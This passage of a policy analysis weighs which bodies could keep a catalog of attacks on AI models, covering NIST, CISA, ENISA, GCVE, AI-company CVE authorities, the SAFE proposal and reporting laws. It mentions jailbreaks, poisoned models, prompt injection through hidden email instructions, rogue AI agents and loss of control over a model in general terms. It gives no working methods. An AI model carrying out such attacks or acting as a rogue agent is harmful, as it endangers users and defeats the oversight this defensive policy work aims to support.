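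Unlike CISA, NIST could check whether a reported weakness is real, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. But NIST doesn't investigate attacks, and its National Vulnerability Database has fallen behind. The number of new flaws grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts added details such as severity scores and product lists to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", NIST computer scientist Harold Booth says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

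Since April 15, 2026, NIST has therefore given priority to flaws listed in the KEV catalog, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical, according to SecurityWeek. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST adds the details only if someone requests them by email and it has time. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has already given one, which probably explains why the LiteLLM flaw from September had only GitHub's score. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the database. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that would rebuild the whole system around CVE records.

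NIST has always prioritized KEV flaws, so a listing now affects whether a flaw gets a full public description. If the CVE Program gave an ID to a weakness in a model, the record would probably lack that description unless CISA listed the weakness or federal agencies used the model.

### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In existing ISACs, companies from one sector, such as health care, exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector. Its members would probably warn each other and the government about vulnerabilities in AI models, among other threats.

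Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters on February 3, 2026, that talks about the AI-ISAC were continuing and there was no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A draft plan was circulating among federal agencies. The AI-ISAC does not seem to have opened since. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centers.

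Companies would also want legal protection before they discussed attacks on their models. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, and gives them some protection from antitrust law and regulators. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned that the act would expire at the end of the month. It was apparently extended, because in mid-November EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) again described it as close to expiry. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council for talks with infrastructure companies, but it lacks the old one's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

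Even if the AI-ISAC opens, it would be an odd choice to keep a public catalog, because an ISAC exists to serve its members. It would be better suited to running a confidential exchange.

The government opened a different body much faster. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find, started in mid-July 2026 after an executive order in June. The Treasury Department, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. It is supposed to check reports, remove duplicates and get fixes to the organizations that need them. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month later had several doubts:

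- Participation is voluntary, so most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to the people who maintain the software.
- Treasury has neither experience in coordinating vulnerabilities nor the trust of researchers.
- Reports arrive through a system that CERT/CC runs, and CERT/CC may not have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.
- A central store of unfixed flaws would attract criminals and foreign governments.

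Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, raised the last three points but thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government ran it well. Others saw the most promise in telling infrastructure operators which flaws to fix first.

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds, not flaws in AI models, so it would need a new assignment to keep an AI catalog. An AI catalog might run into the same trouble, though, because attackers would badly want a collection of jailbreaks that still work, and many of the weaknesses in it would have no fix.

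### Lists in Europe

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as a 2022 EU directive required. The database combines CVE records with information from other sources, gives each flaw a European number as well, and has a separate view for exploited flaws. ENISA has a legal mandate and funding from the EU budget, which looks more secure than a contract one American agency has to renew. But ENISA has a small staff and little experience with models.

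GCVE, another European system, began in April 2025 at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. It is decentralized, so each numbering authority issues its own identifiers without waiting for a central body, whereas CVE numbering authorities work within a scope and rules that the CVE Program sets. GCVE also lets readers compare several lists of exploited flaws, including CISA's.

Such lists can differ a lot, as CISA's and VulnCheck's do. That might be useful for AI models, because people disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Under GCVE, one list could include jailbreaks while another left them out, and AVID wouldn't have had to stop adding vulnerabilities while it waited for everyone to accept one definition. But a reader who finds a model on one list and not on another has to decide which list to trust, and small organizations rely on the KEV catalog because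 it saves them from making such decisions.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

AI companies know more than anyone else about attacks on their models. The CVE Program wants them to be more involved, but as finders of flaws. In April 2026 Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented", and Johannes Clos of ENISA told Infosecurity Magazine that they would be welcome as CNAs.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial in which AI companies that use their models to search other people's software could assign CVE IDs to the flaws they find. They would need reproducible evidence and a human check, and would have to warn the supplier before publishing. They may not assign an ID if the supplier is a CNA. Any other supplier can choose a CNA to handle the flaw, but if nobody has published a record within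 72 hours, the AI company may publish its own. The program will review the results before deciding whether to continue.

An AI company acting as a researcher CNA would have a fairly plain conflict of interest, because it would sometimes judge whether a competitor's product has a vulnerability. Researcher CNAs can't assign IDs for other CNAs' products, which protects the big companies from each other. Anthropic, for example, could not assign an ID for a flaw in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is a CNA. The only protection for a start-up that sells a rival coding agent and hasn't joined the program is the 72 hours it has to find another CNA. The terms include requirements on evidence and coordination but no rule on conflicts of interest.

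Participants must also join the program's working group for researchers. AI companies would therefore gain influence in the CVE Program while it is still deciding which weaknesses in their models should get an ID.

Barring companies from assigning IDs to vulnerabilities in direct competitors' products, or requiring a second CNA to confirm those records, would deal with most of this. The pilot would still do little for a catalog of model weaknesses, because every supplier would still decide first on vulnerabilities in its own products, and OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks.

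### Nonprofits and the candidates compared

MITRE has the most experience of any nonprofit, since it runs the CVE Program, CWE and ATLAS. But it depends on member companies and government contracts, and its contract to run the CVE Program nearly lapsed in April 2025. AVID and the AI Incident Database are more independent, but they have no mandate, and they collect reports of failures and harm without investigating attackers.

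Industry has proposed another nonprofit scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organizations affected and publish advice. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) models it on NASA's aviation reporting system, which lets pilots report mistakes in confidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organizations belong to the alliance behind the proposal, and that companies that join would have to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents. Under the draft, governance would be independent, but the contributors include NVIDIA and Hugging Face, whose products or models could well appear in the reports.

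The table judges each candidate as the keeper of a list that covers AI models, not only AI software.

| Candidate | Mandate | Evidence of attacks on models | Independence from those listed | Funds | Way to dispute an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | exploited software flaws | little, though strong for software | yes, but part of a government in conflict with AI companies | federal budget, after deep cuts | CISA reviews its own entries |
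| CVE Program | naming flaws | none | partial, since vendors assign IDs for their own products | one sponsor | formal appeals |
| NIST | standards and flaw records | none, but it can test models | yes | federal budget, with a backlog | requests by email |
| AI-ISAC | planned | whatever members share | weak, if AI companies are members | undecided | undecided |
| ENISA | EU law | some, through compulsory reports | yes | EU budget | not tested for AI |
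| GCVE | none | whatever its contributors collect | varies by contributor | public, through CIRCL | readers compare lists |
| AI companies | their own products | the best | no | ample | each company's own policy |
| AVID, SAFE and other nonprofits | none | voluntary reports | varies | grants and members | varies |

CISA and ENISA come closest to being able to keep the catalog. People follow CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, but the agency has too little access to AI companies. ENISA has a growing legal right to information, but its own list does not yet have the same standing.

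### Who would supply the evidence

Evidence of attacks on models would have to come mostly from the providers, who have little reason to volunteer it. Laws now require some reports, but none of these laws was written to support a catalog.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. The requirement also covers products that were already on sale when it took effect. Most of the act's other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

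How far this reaches AI models depends on how people use them:

- The act covers programs that customers install, such as a commercial coding agent, just like other software.
- It also covers processing on the manufacturer's servers if the installed program can't do its job without it. A weakness in the model behind a coding agent might therefore count.
- A chatbot that people use only through a website is mostly outside the act. Other EU rules cover cloud services.
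- Open-weight models are doubtful. The act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights consists of numbers. It also exempts open-source products that nobody supplies commercially.

Even a company covered by the act will report a weakness only if it considers it a vulnerability. A company that treats jailbreaks as a safety matter, as OpenAI does, might never report one. If outsiders learn anything new from these reports, it will most likely be about prompt injections in installed applications.

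The reports are also confidential. ENISA adds a flaw to the European database only after a fix or mitigation is available and the manufacturer agrees. This gives the manufacturer influence over the public entry that CISA doesn't give vendors. Still, ENISA would know that an attack had happened, and a catalog keeper with access to that information could judge whether the public record was missing something important.

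#### Laws on AI incidents

Laws on AI safety require model developers to report serious harm, but not weaknesses that attackers are using. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. California's definition of such an incident includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The jailbreak of Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign probably would not have qualified, because nobody has reported physical injuries from it.

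The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report them to national authorities. A serious incident is one that causes harm such as a death, major damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An attacker who steals a company's emails through its AI assistant would usually cause none of these.

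California keeps the reports it receives out of public records and plans to publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027. The law would be more useful to a catalog if it also covered confirmed attacks that defeated a model's safeguards, regardless of the harm they caused, but the state would then need staff to tell real attacks from ordinary misuse. CISA's rule on cyber incidents would cover infrastructure companies, but it was still unfinished when Andersen spoke in February 2026.

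#### Voluntary reports and FLARE-AI

Researchers and victims could fill part of the gap if reporting were easier. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found that:

- Many researchers didn't know that the reporting channels of OpenAI and Anthropic existed, or which one to use.
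- Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
- The forms range from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in MITRE ATLAS's.
- Most forms ask only for the name of the model, or leave the rest to an open-ended box. Developers need the version and whether people reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that lets someone send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has six required fields, asks further questions based on earlier answers, and produces machine-readable output. CERT/CC, MITRE, the OECD, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with the team behind it, so it has a better chance of adoption than most academic proposals.

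A catalog's keeper would benefit chiefly from having every report name the model, its version and how people accessed it, which would solve much of the problem of matching reports. The keeper would still have to find out whether there was an attacker, because FLARE-AI accepts incidents as well as flaws. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, which can include an accident.

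Some evidence is also illegal to hold, such as child sexual abuse material that a model has produced. Only one of the 12 systems advises reporters on this. A public keeper would need clear rules on such material before accepting reports about image generators.

### Four forms

The keeper's identity and the catalog's form depend on each other. CISA could hardly run a confidential club for AI companies, for example, and an ISAC could hardly give orders to federal agencies. Four forms seem realistic:

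| Form | Likely keeper | Extra cost | Coverage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | CISA, MITRE and others, each as now | none | AI software; some prompt injections | poisoned models stay in use because no authority lists them |
| Extended KEV catalog | CISA | low to moderate | the above, plus poisoned models and more prompt injections | mistaken entries that agencies must obey |
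| Public list of techniques | MITRE | low | all kinds of attack, in general terms | too vague to act on, or specific enough to help attackers |
| Restricted list with public summaries | SAFE or an ISAC | high | everything members report, including jailbreaks | leaks, and outsiders who get no warning |

#### The present arrangement

Existing lists already cover the AI flaws that attackers exploit most visibly. Confirmed, publicly known attacks on models would fill perhaps a handful of entries a year, which is very little work for a new institution. CISA and NIST might protect more people by using any extra staff to speed up their current lists.

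That argument is strong for jailbreaks but weak for poisoned models, since warnings on model pages have done little to keep flagged models out of other people's projects. The number of known attacks is also low partly because almost nobody is currently required to look for them or report them.

#### An extended KEV catalog

CISA could probably extend the catalog to poisoned models without changing its three criteria. Poisoned models can get CVE IDs, and the required action would be to delete the file and anything derived from it. The notes could include the file's fingerprint. The 2026 directive would also work, because although a model file doesn't fit neatly into its questions about automated attacks and total control, every possible answer gives a listed flaw a deadline of 3 or 14 days.

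CISA would need a few specialists and a better supply of CVE records. It would have to persuade CNAs to write records for poisoned models, and then show that an attacker had used such a model, which is harder than showing that the file is dangerous. It might count the deliberate distribution of a poisoned file as an attack in itself. That would stretch the definition of exploitation only slightly, since failed attempts already count.

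The catalog would exclude models popular only with hobbyists. A mistake would also do more damage than on a voluntary list, because agencies might have to remove a harmless model and everything they had built on it. This form of the catalog would also exclude jailbreaks, which fail the third criterion.

#### A public list of techniques

MITRE could create this list by adding the month of the latest confirmed attack and the kind of product involved to the realized techniques in ATLAS. For example, an administrator deciding whether to let an AI assistant read outside email would learn that attackers had used hidden instructions in email as recently as last month. Most of the extra work would be confirming attacks.

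A catalog kept by MITRE is the only public form that would cover jailbreaks, copying of models and prompt injection together. Its entries needn't name a company, which avoids disputes over whose model is at fault. But it would also put no pressure on any company, and nobody would have to act on it. MITRE would have to keep the entries on jailbreaks general so that they didn't work as instructions. Evidence would be the hardest thing to get, since MITRE has no legal right to see anyone's logs. It would depend on the companies' misuse reports and on what members of AI Incident Sharing let it publish.

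#### A restricted list with public summaries

In this form, AI companies and a small group of outside experts would share full details, and the public would get summaries. SAFE is the closest current proposal. The Linux Foundation envisions that SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings, without blaming the companies that reported incidents. These would be more useful than California's yearly totals because security teams could apply them directly.

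This form suits jailbreaks best, because developers could learn of a method privately and retrain their models before it spread. The keeper could also compare reports from several companies and notice that the same group was attacking all of them, which no single company can see. But it is the most expensive of the four forms, because it needs secure storage, vetting of members and legal agreements that would hold even if the 2015 information-sharing law lapsed.

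It could also leave out people who need the information. If the members were mostly American, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI might get no warning about a jailbreak that works on its open-weight models, and the companies worldwide that run those models would be exposed.

Members would also have an interest in keeping the summaries bland. An independent editor could limit this if the founding agreement gave the editor, not the members, the final say on what to publish after a fixed delay. The agreement should also require the scheme to publish regular figures on how many incidents it has received and how long members took to act on them. Without these figures, outsiders couldn't tell whether the scheme worked, which is already the case with MITRE's AI Incident Sharing.
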